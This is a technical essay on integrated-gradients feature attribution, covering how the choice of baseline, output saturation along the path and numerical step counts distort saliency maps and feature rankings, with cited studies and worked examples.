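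Bardhan and colleagues give three reasons against using zeros. Some features can never be 0. For an angle between −π and π, a value of 0 is a particular direction and not a lack of information. And a vector of zeros usually does not describe any physical object. They therefore compared three baselines, averaging the credits over 5,000 signal collisions each time:

- a vector of zeros
- 200 background collisions, 20 from each of ten processes, with the credits averaged equally
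- the same 200 collisions, with each process weighted by how often it occurs

H_T, the sum of the momenta perpendicular to the beam, ranked first with all three baselines. This was plausible, because the heavy quarks give signal collisions a much higher H_T than the background. The lepton's momentum and the missing energy should also be high in the signal, but neither was among the top features with the zero baseline. Instead, the top five included the masses of individual jets, which barely separate signal from background.

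The difference factor may be part of the reason. A jet mass can be far from zero in both kinds of collision, so a zero baseline gives it a large difference factor even when its value is ordinary. If so, this is the reverse of the beetle problem, because a feature far from the baseline gets too much credit. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the jet masses also reached the top five with the equally weighted background collisions. They ranked much lower only when the weights reflected how often each process occurs.

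To test the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features, adding more step by step. Up to about 15 features, the rankings that used background collisions as the baseline gave higher accuracy and a better chance of detecting the signal than the ranking that used zeros. Performance levelled off at about 12 features. They also tried an ablation test but found no clear pattern, which they attribute mostly to the many features that contain overlapping information.

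The retraining result is good evidence that background collisions are a better baseline for finding useful features. It is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because a retrained network may use one feature as a substitute for another. It also does not isolate the effect of low credit near the baseline, because changing the baseline changes every feature's distance from it and every feature's average gradient.

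Bardhan and colleagues point out that if the single background collision chosen as the baseline happens to have a high H_T, then H_T gets little credit, although it is the feature that best identifies the signal. To avoid this, they averaged over many collisions. The problem can therefore arise with a realistic baseline as well as with an unnatural one, such as a vector of zeros.

### Words with short vectors

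For text, the usual baseline is the all-zero embedding, and the evidence of harm consists of arguments more than documented cases. A program calculates one credit for each coordinate of a word's embedding, and users commonly add these to get one number per word. If the word's embedding is e and its average gradient is g, the word's credit is

credit = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_d g_d

The size of this sum cannot exceed the length of e multiplied by the length of g. A word with a short vector therefore gets little credit unless the gradient is large. For example, a word with the embedding (0.1, −0.1) and the average gradient (3, −2) gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A word with a long vector can also get little credit. With the same gradient, the embedding (1, 1.5) gets 3 − 3 = 0, because the two products cancel.

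The problem is less severe for text than for images, for two reasons. A photograph can contain thousands of perfectly black pixels, but no word has exactly the all-zero vector, so words lose only part of their credit. Sundararajan and colleagues also justified this baseline on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. If this is true of a particular model, its short-vector words deserve little credit, whereas nothing comparable makes dark pixels unimportant to an image classifier.

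This tendency can have exceptions. If a model gave a short vector to "not" but depended on the word to recognise a negative review, "not" would be like the black beetle, an important feature that gets little credit because it is close to the baseline. A researcher could look for such words by replacing each word in turn and comparing the change in output with the length of the word's vector.

### The case for zero credit

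Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by comparing attribution to blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network, the baseline represents this absence, so a pixel at its baseline value counts as absent and should not get credit for the prediction.

This idea is simplest in cooperative game theory, from which the mathematics of integrated gradients comes. There, a participant can stay out of a project and so contribute nothing. A pixel can't be left out in the same way, because a network needs a number for every pixel. The user has to choose a number to represent "missing", and any number they choose also represents a visible colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts that missing features should get no credit, but argues that the pixels of a black whale are not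 missing.

A second defence is that a baseline makes the question explicit. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. With three baselines, the researchers got answers to three questions:

| Baseline | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | Credit spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics |
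| Average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Credit mainly on land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler than 2025 by 0.3°C? | Only small credits |

None of these results is an error. A region that was as warm in 2022 as in 1850–1880 should get no credit for the warming since then, however strongly the network would react if the region's temperature changed. Rescaling each map to its own maximum can also mislead. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients divides up a difference about fifty times as large as with the 2025 baseline, but after rescaling, both maps look equally bright.

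In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black image more firmly than most. They argue that an attribution without a stated baseline means nothing, and compare the baseline to the ground against which we measure a car's speed. They say that people implicitly use a black image as the reference when they describe a picture, and that both people and models work from numerical pixel values, for which the natural reference is 0. An object detector may still output boxes and class scores for a black image. Cui and Fan accept these outputs as the reference values, which drops the 2017 requirement that the baseline score be near zero.

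Their demand for a stated baseline is convincing, but their case for black is weaker, because the colour that has the value 0 depends on a convention. Suppose a network F reads handwritten digits stored as white strokes on black. A second network G reads black ink on white paper by inverting the picture and passing it to F, so that G(x) = F(1 − x). The two networks recognise digits in the same way, but with a black baseline, integrated gradients can credit only the strokes for F and only the paper for G. To get matching maps, the user has to give G a white baseline. The value 0 is therefore not neutral in itself, since it represents a blank page for F but a page covered in ink for G.

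### The case against zero credit

The opposing argument is that the low credit misleads people who read the maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* introduces attributions by saying that a score close to zero means the feature did not influence the output, and many users probably read saliency maps this way. With a black baseline, this reading is wrong for a black pixel that the network needs. It is also wrong for the dark-centre example, where the centre gets close to zero credit even though brightening it could remove the whole output.

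The article illustrates the danger with a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a blood sugar reading of 0, which would be fatal, and the user applies integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros to explain the model's high-risk prediction. Blood sugar gets no credit because the reading equals the baseline.

Suppose a model predicts risk from blood sugar alone. The risk is 1 − g/70 for a blood sugar g below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and 0 otherwise. The credit for blood sugar is then the risk at the patient's reading minus the risk at the baseline. The table compares a baseline of zero with a baseline of 90, which is a healthy reading.

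| Patient's reading | Risk | Credit with baseline 0 | Credit with baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The zero baseline does more harm than the original thought experiment suggests. A patient with a blood sugar reading of 35 is in danger, but blood sugar gets a credit of −0.5, as if it protected the patient. That credit is correct relative to a reading of 0, which is even more dangerous. But a doctor wants to know how the patient differs from someone healthy, and credits computed with the baseline of 90 measure that difference.

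The last row supports the defenders of zero credit. With the healthy baseline, a healthy patient's blood sugar gets no credit, as the doctor would expect. A rule that credited every feature the model is sensitive to would also credit this patient's blood sugar, because a change in it could raise the risk. The blood-sugar case therefore shows that a reading of 0 represents absence poorly, but not that a feature at a well-chosen baseline should get credit.

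This case is also easier to avoid than the beetle. The model gives a reading of 0 the highest possible risk, so a baseline of 0 fails the 2017 test of a near-zero score, and a user who followed that advice would have rejected it. The black image passes the test for "beetle", but using it as the baseline still gives the beetle's body little credit, so the beetle is the more serious objection to the 2017 advice.

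### Which reading the evidence supports

The two sides mostly disagree about what the credit should measure. Zero credit is correct if it means a feature's share of the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, and the arguments from absence, the temperature maps and the healthy patient all support this reading. But the beetle and the patient with no blood sugar show that a feature can get zero credit even when the model relies on it. The Lorenz network shows the difference most clearly, because its inputs get little credit near the centre even though the equations confirm that the forecast is highly sensitive there.

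Higgs and colleagues defend low scores near the average when discussing a simpler method, which multiplies each input by its gradient. They write that a standardised variable near its mean "rightly receives little attribution" because near-average conditions have little predictive leverage. This is reasonable if leverage means how far the variable has moved the forecast from the average forecast. It is not true if leverage means how much a small change in the variable would alter the forecast, since their own gradient scores are largest near the centre of the attractor. A comparison with the average therefore suits a forecaster who wants to know why today's forecast is unusual, but the gradient is better for finding where a measurement error would do most damage.

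One test that critics proposed makes the same assumption as a black baseline, that black means a feature is absent. Kapishnikov and colleagues require that a feature get credit if removing it changes the output, and they define removal as setting the feature to 0. A black pixel is already 0, so removing it changes nothing and the test does not require credit for it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can therefore pass this test at every black pixel of the beetle. To detect the missing credit, the test would have to replace the black pixels with another colour.

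Sarpong and Commey regard attributions from different baselines as answers to different questions, and they want researchers to publish the baseline and their other assumptions with every map or ranking. They also warn against treating an attribution as a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone changed the feature. Most attribution methods do not measure this without further assumptions.

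Reporting the baseline in the caption would prevent some mistakes. A reader who knows that a saliency map compares a black beetle with a black image will understand why the body is dark in the map, and will not conclude that the network ignored it. But the reader still won't know whether the network needed the body to be black. To find that out, someone has to recolour the body and run the network again, or use a baseline in which the body is not black.

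## How a flat output adds noise to the attributions

The black beetle's body loses credit because of the difference factor. Another fault in saliency maps is bright specks scattered on pixels far from the object. The difference factor cannot explain why these pixels have large average gradients. They have them partly because integrated gradients samples the whole path evenly, although an image classifier's output is nearly flat over much of it.

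*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) follows the network Inception-v3 along the path from a grey image to a photograph of a harvester. The logit for "harvester", which is the network's score for that class before conversion to a probability, rises mostly before α = 0.33 and then stays almost constant. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023), the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 before α = 0.2. With 50 evenly spaced points on such a path, about 10 lie on the climb and 40 after it.

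A flat output does not imply that the gradients at those 40 points are close to zero, though users of integrated gradients often assume they are. If they were, the points would add almost nothing to any pixel's credit, and the map would mainly show which pixels raised the output.

### Large credits on a flat path

The directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes along the path. It is a sum with one term per feature, and each term is the feature's difference factor times its slope. This sum can be zero even when its terms are large. Suppose two features both move from 0 to 1, and the output has a slope of +5 for one and −5 for the other along the whole path. The output stays the same because 5 − 5 = 0, but the features get credits of +5 and −5.

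Adding a third feature gives a model whose output rises and then flattens:

F(w, u, v) = min(1, 4w) + 5(u − v)

With a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 1, 1), u and v are equal everywhere on the path, so the output there depends only on w. The output climbs from 0 to 1 by α = 0.25 and stays at 1. Integrated gradients gives credits of 1 to w, 5 to u and −5 to v, even though only w raised the output. Three quarters of the credit for both u and v comes from the flat part of the path.

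These credits contain no numerical error, so more steps would not change them. They also reflect the model's behavior, because raising u alone by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.5. Large credits from a flat stretch can therefore come from real influences that cancel. Calling them noise requires evidence that they describe the model badly or change erratically when the input barely changes.

When the output is flat, the gradient is either zero or at right angles to the path. *IG2* (2024) takes a saturated stretch as a sign that the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example of zero gradient, a single ReLU unit whose input stays negative along the whole path from the baseline (−1, −1). Every feature therefore gets zero credit, even though moving the input slightly, to (2.1, 0), would raise the output. The resulting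 attribution map is empty, whereas a flat path with large opposing gradients produces a noisy map.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, suggest that gradients stay large in image classifiers because every image on the path is very close to images off the path that score much higher or lower. This property also makes adversarial examples possible. If a tiny step off the path can change the score a lot, the gradients in those directions must be large, even where the score along the path is constant.

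### Splitting the path at 90% of the rise

To find out how much the flat part contributes, Miglani and colleagues cut the path in two. The cut α* is the first point at which the output has covered more than 90% of the distance from F(x') to F(x). Their method, Split Integrated Gradients, computes a separate credit for each part:

LeftIG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀^α* ∂F/∂x_i dα

RightIG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫_α*¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα

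A feature's Left IG and Right IG credits add up to its ordinary IG credit. Completeness also applies to each part separately, so the Left IG credits sum to 90% of the output change and the Right IG credits to the remaining 10%, but it doesn't determine the individual credits within each part. The following invented example has three pixels and an output change of 1.

| Part of the path | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
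|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the cut | 2.0 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Whole path | 2.5 | −1.65 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

Positive and negative credits after the cut nearly cancel when summed across pixels, but they remain visible in a saliency map, which shows each pixel separately. Pixel 2, for example, has a large negative total credit even though it helped raise the output.

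Miglani and colleagues ran the comparison on 2,500 photographs from the ImageNet validation set with three networks. They explained the logit of the labelled class, using a baseline of zeros and 200 steps. They compared the sizes of the two maps using norms, mainly the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared credits. They also calculated the cosine similarity between maps, which is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated.

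| Average with the cut at 90% | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the cut, α* | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| Norm of Right IG divided by norm of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of Left IG and Right IG | 0.259 | 0.350 | 0.469 |
| Similarity of Left IG and the full map | 0.627 | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| Similarity of Right IG and the full map | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.867 |

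In all three networks, the part of the path that adds the last 10% of the output produces a larger map than the rise before it. The two maps have different patterns, and the full map resembles the larger one more closely. Measuring size by the sum of absolute credits gives similar ratios, between 1.82 and 2.54.

The result does not depend on cutting at 90%. With the cut at 95%, the L2 ratios fall to 2.08, 1.45 and 1.22, and at 99% they fall to 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76. So even for VGG-19, a stretch that adds 1% of the output yields a map about three quarters as large as the map from the rest of the path.

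Miglani and colleagues explain this mostly by the length of the flat part of the path. In the harvester example, the gradient is largest where the logit climbs, but it stays well above zero afterwards, and the flat part is longer. Length fits the Inception-v3 result, where 72% of the path lies after the average cut and 28% before it, a ratio of 2.6. For VGG-19, the two parts are almost equally long, so length alone does not explain a ratio of 1.73. Averaging may explain some of the gap, because a few photographs with a very early cut can raise an average of ratios. Gradients may also change direction more while the logit rises, and so partly cancel there.

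### Evidence that the flat part describes the model worse

A large map from the flat part is a problem only if it is inaccurate, so Miglani and colleagues tested in two ways how well it describes the model. To measure faithfulness, they ranked the pixels by credit and set them to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. The area between the two output curves is 0 if the ranking makes no difference and grows as the ranking improves.

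Sensitivity here is the largest change in the map across ten small random alterations to each photograph, divided by the size of the original map. A lower value means a more stable map.

| Test | Network | Left IG | Right IG | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
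| Sensitivity (lower is better) | Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| | VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

Left IG does best in every row and Right IG worst. The ranking from the flat part still scores more than half as well as the ranking from the rise, so some of the flat part's credit falls on pixels the network uses. Dropping the flat part improves the full map only moderately, by 11% to 17% in faithfulness and 5% to 16% in sensitivity. Left IG still changes by more than half its own size when the photograph changes slightly, so saturation is only one of several sources of noise.

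Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known correct attributions to check their maps against. They also tested only standard image classifiers and called for tests on other tasks.

Walker and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt, using a black baseline and 50 steps. Left IG beat ordinary integrated gradients on all three networks in each of four tests that add or remove pixels in order of credit. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, the average score on ResNet-101 was 0.148 for Left IG and 0.181 for ordinary integrated gradients, where lower is better. Leaving out the flat part therefore helps beyond the original three networks, at least for image classifiers of the same general type.

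### Three segments instead of two

Recent measurements suggest that the path is better divided into three segments than two. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, averaged the output over 100 ImageNet photographs at each of 200 steps. The average is flat at first, then changes rapidly, then stays flat until the path reaches the input. They describe the gradient spikes on both flat segments as noisier than those in between.

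Split Integrated Gradients includes the flat start in the rise, because it splits the path only once, where the output reaches 90%. Left IG can therefore still contain noise from gradients near the baseline, which may be one reason it remains so sensitive to small changes in the photograph. Nobody has published separate faithfulness scores for the three segments, as Miglani and colleagues did for two, so it is unclear how much the flat start matters.

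Myana and colleagues' method gives more weight to pixels with large gradients. In a side experiment, they tested a variant in which this preference grew stronger towards the input, so it was strongest on the plateau. The variant scored worse on all six networks, by 0.20 to 0.35, in a deletion test like Walker's. They attribute the losses partly to amplified noise on the plateau. That is plausible, but the variant also treated pixels more equally near the baseline, so it may have lost useful information there as well.

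### Why the errors do not average out

How much averaging reduces the noise in integrated gradients depends on how long an error persists as α increases. If the gradient of an irrelevant pixel has an error of typical size 1 at each of 100 points, the average has an error of only about 0.1 when the errors are independent, but still 1 when the error is the same at every point.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes the convenient assumption that the gradient is a smooth signal plus noise that averages zero and is uncorrelated from one point to the next. But in 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues took the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the path to a photograph of a house finch and computed their cosine similarity to the gradients at all other points. Gradients along the path tended to correlate, so their errors did not reliably cancel.

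They also found that the gradient's norm was about ten times as large as the directional derivative. In their example, the directional derivative is close to 0 from α = 0.3 onwards, while the gradient stays large. Most of the gradient therefore points in directions the path doesn't follow, but integrated gradients still divides it among the pixels.

Each of these plots shows a single image, but the larger study by Miglani and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For Inception-v3, the average cut is at 0.28, which puts 56 of the 200 steps before it and 144 after it. If errors at different steps were independent and equally large, the map from the steps after the cut would be about √(144/56) = 1.6 times the size of the map from the steps before it. Smaller gradients on the flat part would lower that figure further. The measured ratio is 2.48, much closer to the 2.6 expected if gradients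 kept their direction within each part. This estimate is rough because it uses averages, but the measured ratio is hard to reconcile with independent errors.

Myana and colleagues found evidence of some cancellation. When they modified their method to account for each gradient's sign, the overlap between the maps and the objects in the photographs rose from between 0.11 and 0.16 to between 0.18 and 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. They attribute this to gradients on the object usually keeping their sign along the path, while those on the background alternate and cancel. Integrated gradients also adds signed gradients, so it should benefit too. The two findings are compatible if background gradients keep their direction over short distances and change it over longer ones.

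Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised a test with a known answer. They added up the credits along a loop of three straight segments, from a photograph to two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's true credit is 0 because the loop ends where it began. Over 10,000 such loops, using 200 photographs, the mean squared error of integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of their own method, which chooses its path to avoid steep gradients.

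This test detects more than noise, though. For example, suppose a path for the smooth function F = uv goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), and straight back to (0, 0). The first leg gives no credit, the second gives 1 to v, and the third gives −1/2 to each feature. The totals are −1/2 for u and +1/2 for v. They are nonzero even without noise because credit depends on the route whenever features interact. The lower error on closed trips therefore shows that the new method depends less on the route, and only indirectly that it removes noise.

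### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

The amount of noise from the plateau also depends on which output the user explains. Classifiers turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes. Let S be the resulting probability of the target class t. Its slope with respect to feature i is

∂S/∂x_i = S(1 − S) × (∂F_t/∂x_i − R_i)

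where F_t is the target's logit and R_i is the average slope of the other classes' logits, weighted by their probabilities. Explaining the probability thus multiplies the gradient of the target's logit by S(1 − S). Miglani and colleagues derive this factor for the target's own logit, and the formula shows that it applies to the contribution of the other classes too.

| Probability S | Factor S(1 − S) |
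|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999961 (the fireboat photograph) | 0.000039 |

If the probability levels off near 1, the factor shrinks the gradients on the plateau, and their noise, almost to zero. This is much of the reason the gradient at the input was so small for the fireboat. If the probability levels off at 0.5, the factor is at its largest, and gradients on the plateau count 25 times as much as equally large ones at the start, where S might be 0.01. Miglani and colleagues therefore warn that softmax can either mute or amplify the saturated gradients, though the amplification is only relative because the factor never exceeds 0.25.

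Choosing the probability also changes what the map explains. A pixel can now get credit for lowering a rival class's logit, and a rise in the target's logit gets little credit while S is close to 0. Softmax therefore does not solve saturation in general. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path, and comparing the full map with Left IG if the plateau contributes a lot.

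### Saturation and the difference factor in one map

Saturation and the difference factor are separate causes of misleading maps. Saturation affects the average gradient, while the difference factor depends only on the input and the baseline.

Either effect can occur without the other. In the dark-centre example with a black baseline, the output rises along the whole path, yet the centre's credit is only −0.025. In the model with w, u and v, all three features are equally far from the baseline, so distance cannot explain why u and v get five times as much credit as w.

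Low credit near the baseline and noise from saturation can both affect the same photograph. In this invented example, the baseline is black, and the output rises over the first 30% of the path and stays flat over the remaining 70%. A dark object pixel causes the entire rise. Two bright background pixels have opposite slopes on the flat part.

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope during the rise | Slope on the flat part | Average gradient | Credit |
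|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.06 |
| Background 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Background 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.63 |

In a map of absolute values, each background pixel is more than ten times as bright as the object. The object has the largest average gradient of the three, but it gets little credit because it is close to black. The background pixels' average gradients come entirely from the flat part, and these pixels keep most of the resulting credit because they are far from black.

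If the output rises steadily, Left IG stops at α = 0.27, where 90% of the rise is complete. This would remove the background credits and leave 0.02 × 10 × 0.27 = 0.054 on the object pixel, which would be the brightest after rescaling. But Left IG also multiplies by x_i − x'_i, so a perfectly black object pixel would still get 0. A white baseline would let that pixel receive credit, but the path from white to the photograph can have its own flat stretch.

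## How distance from the baseline magnifies or hides noise

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient, including any noise from the flat part of the path, by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. The same amount of noise therefore produces a bright speck on a pixel far from its baseline value and almost nothing on a pixel close to it.

### The same noise at different distances

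Write d for the difference factor, g for the average gradient without noise, and e for a random error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of σ. The pixel's credit is

d × (g + e) = dg + de

The signal dg and the noise de both grow in proportion to the distance, so a pixel's signal-to-noise ratio, g/σ, is the same at every distance. Distance does change how pixels rank against each other. Suppose the baseline is black, and a photograph contains a dark pixel that the model relies on and a bright pixel that it ignores.

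| Pixel | Difference factor | Average gradient | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, relevant | 0.05 | 2 ± 0.5 | 0.10 ± 0.025 |
| Bright, irrelevant | 0.9 | 0 ± 0.5 | 0 ± 0.45 |

The dark pixel's credit is four times its own noise, so that credit is fairly reliable. But the bright pixel's noise is more than four times the dark pixel's credit. If the noise is Gaussian, the bright pixel's credit falls outside the range from −0.10 to 0.10 about 82% of the time, which makes the bright pixel look more important in a map of absolute values. Including the dark pixel's own noise barely changes this result. Ranking the pixels by average gradient alone would put the bright one first only about 0.5% of the time.

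In the next table, the relevant pixel moves away from black, its average gradient stays at 2 ± 0.5, and the noise includes contributions from both pixels.

| Brightness of the relevant pixel | Its credit | Chance that the irrelevant pixel at 0.9 outranks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.025 | 82% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 ± 0.075 | 51% |
| 0.45 | 0.90 ± 0.225 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.80 ± 0.45 | 0.5% |

In a photograph with 10,000 irrelevant pixels at 0.9, about 8,200 of them would outrank a relevant pixel at 0.05, but only about 50 would outrank a relevant pixel at 0.9.

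The difference factor can also make a map look cleaner than the gradients behind it. An irrelevant pixel at 0.05 gets a credit of 0 ± 0.025, which is too small to see next to credits of 1 or more. A photograph's black background will therefore look clean in the map, even if the gradients there are as noisy as anywhere else.

A test with computer-rendered scenes suggests that this effect can be large. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, trained a network to answer questions about coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. The answer to a question about the material of a small cyan sphere depends only on that sphere, so they could measure what share of the credit fell on the right object. The share was 0.71 with a grey baseline, set to the average colour of the training images, and 0.27 with a black baseline.

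The grey surface's noise is visible with a black baseline, which is far from the surface's color, and hidden with a grey baseline, which is close to it. Arras and colleagues expect the same effect in a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. They write that if they had shifted the pixel values to average 0, the background would have received almost no credit and the method would probably have scored better.

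We can't attribute all of the difference between 0.27 and 0.71 to hidden noise, because changing the baseline also changes the path and therefore the average gradients. A grey baseline would also hide the grey objects in the scenes along with the background, and an average over all questions does not show that loss.

### Sign changes around a grey baseline

With a black baseline, the difference factor is never negative because no pixel is darker than black. With a grey baseline of 0.5, its sign depends on whether the pixel is above or below 0.5. If the average gradient is 10, a pixel at 0.49 gets a credit of −0.1 and a pixel at 0.51 gets +0.1. In a photograph of an evenly lit grey wall, slight sensor noise is enough to produce both pixel values side by side, so the map shows the wall as a speckle of positive and negative credits.

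The grey baseline makes the sensor noise more visible without amplifying it. With a black baseline and the same average gradient, the two pixels would get credits of 4.9 and 5.1. These also differ by 0.2, but that is only 4% of a strong credit, so the wall would look even. The grey baseline removes the 5 that the pixels have in common and leaves only the fluctuation.

How visible the speckle is depends on the rest of the picture. If the program sets full brightness at a credit of 5, the speckle appears at about brightness level 5 out of 255, which looks black. If full brightness is set at 0.2, the speckle appears at half brightness.

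Both signs are correct for the comparison with grey. A positive average gradient means that brightening the pixel raises the output, so a pixel slightly darker than the baseline lowers it. The signs don't mean that one patch of wall supports the prediction and the patch next to it opposes it. Smooth shading can mislead in a similar way. If the wall brightens gradually from 0.4 to 0.6, the credits run from −1 to +1, and a map of absolute values shows a dark line where the brightness passes 0.5, although the wall has no line there.

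Users can get a mid-range baseline without choosing one. For a network that subtracts the ImageNet averages, the default baseline of zeros corresponds to a red value of 0.485, which falls between levels 123 and 124 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing a pixel's red value from 123 to 124 can therefore reverse the sign of its red credit.

The difference between the input and the baseline cannot explain every speckled map. Schut and colleagues observe that integrated gradients often puts strong positive and negative credits close together in nearly constant parts of an image, illustrating this with photographs of Dalmatians. A patch of white fur is brighter than both a black and an average-colour baseline, so its differences from either baseline are all positive. Sign changes within the patch must therefore come from the average gradients.

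A user can tell which cause produced the speckle by dividing each credit by its difference factor, wherever that factor is not zero. The division gives the average gradient. If the average gradients are even across a patch but the credits are speckled, the speckle comes from the difference factor.

### Speckle from a single random baseline

Some users replace the constant colour with random noise, drawing each baseline pixel independently between 0 and 1, so that no single colour disappears from the map. But as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, some baseline pixels will by chance be close in value to the corresponding input pixels, and those input pixels will get little credit.

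A pixel with a brightness between 0.05 and 0.95 has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, this happens to about 5,000 pixels, scattered at random. In a colour image, all three channels must be this close to their baseline values at once, which happens to about 50 pixels.

A random baseline gives scattered pixels low credit and gives the other pixels random weights. In a patch with a brightness of 0.5 and an average gradient of 2 throughout, each pixel's credit is 2 × (0.5 − x'), where x' is its baseline value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The credit is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. About half the pixels get negative credit, and neighbours that the model treats alike can get 0.04 and −0.9. In a black patch with the same gradient, the credits all have the same sign but range from −2 to 0.

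Kapishnikov and colleagues object to random baselines partly because the map changes with each new baseline, and partly because the random weights can create patterns that look like real attributions. Averaging over many random baselines evens out the weights but takes more computation.

### Errors from too few points

The noise described so far would remain even with an exact integral. Using too few points on the path adds a numerical error. *IDGI* (2023), which proposes a way to reduce noise in such maps, makes the same distinction and does not address the numerical error.

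If the computed average gradient of feature i is off by ε_i, its credit is off by (x_i − x'_i) × ε_i. Numerical errors therefore also grow with distance. The completeness gap is the sum of these errors:

gap = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ε_i

Schut and colleagues give an example in which estimating the credit from a single point misses all of it. The model is F(a) = ReLU(a), with a baseline of −2 and an input of 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Halfway along the path, a is −0.5 and the slope is 0, so the computed credit is 3 × 0 = 0 instead of the correct 1. The completeness check reveals this error because the computed credit differs from the change in output by 1.

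Adding two features hides the noise. Let F(w, a, b) = w + ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), where w moves from 0 to 1 and both a and b move from −2 to 1.

| Feature | Exact credit | Credit from one point halfway |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

The gap is now 0, but two of the three credits are wrong by their full size.

Errors can also cancel by chance when there are many features. Suppose the credits of 10,000 pixels are each off by 0.01, with random signs, and the output changes by 20 along the path. The errors typically add up to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, or 5% of the change in output, which is the tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested in 2017. The absolute errors add up to 100, five times the change in output.

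Saturation weakens the check further. On a stretch of the path where the output is flat, the directional derivative stays close to 0 even if the slopes for individual pixels change a lot from point to point, so a few points are enough to integrate it accurately. The gap measures only the error in that integral, so the attributions of individual pixels can pick up large errors on the flat stretch without widening the gap.

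How fast the error shrinks depends on where the program places the points. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, by Kamalov and colleagues, gives the rates for a related method. Halving the error takes about four times as many points with random sampling, but only twice as many with an evenly spaced sum if the model is smooth. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that taking each gradient in the middle of its interval can be more accurate for smooth models, with no extra gradient evaluations. For the earlier example u²v, where the exact total is 2, ten midpoints give 1.995, while the right-hand sum with ten points gave 2.310. ReLU networks may gain less because their slopes change abruptly.

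### What changes when researchers add steps

For the image classifier Inception-v3, the gap closes slowly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* measured it as a fraction of the change in output on about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) varied the number of steps on the same network and calculated insertion scores. The insertion test reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the model's output as the picture fills in, so a higher score is better.

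| Steps | Completeness gap | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | – |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.129 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.133 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.135 |

Between 32 and 128 steps, the gap shrinks by more than four fifths, but the insertion score rises by only about 5%. Of the ten networks Singhi and Kumari tested, eight gained at most 0.006 in score from this increase in steps, and the two deepest ResNets gained 0.018 and 0.021. They conclude that each step beyond about 32 brings little improvement.

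One possible reason is that most of the noise in these maps does not come from numerical error, so computing the integral more accurately does not remove it. Another is that the insertion score depends only on the order of the pixels and may miss errors in the size of their credits. In either case, 32 steps may be enough to rank the pixels roughly but not to treat their credits as amounts, since the computed total is still off by more than a third.

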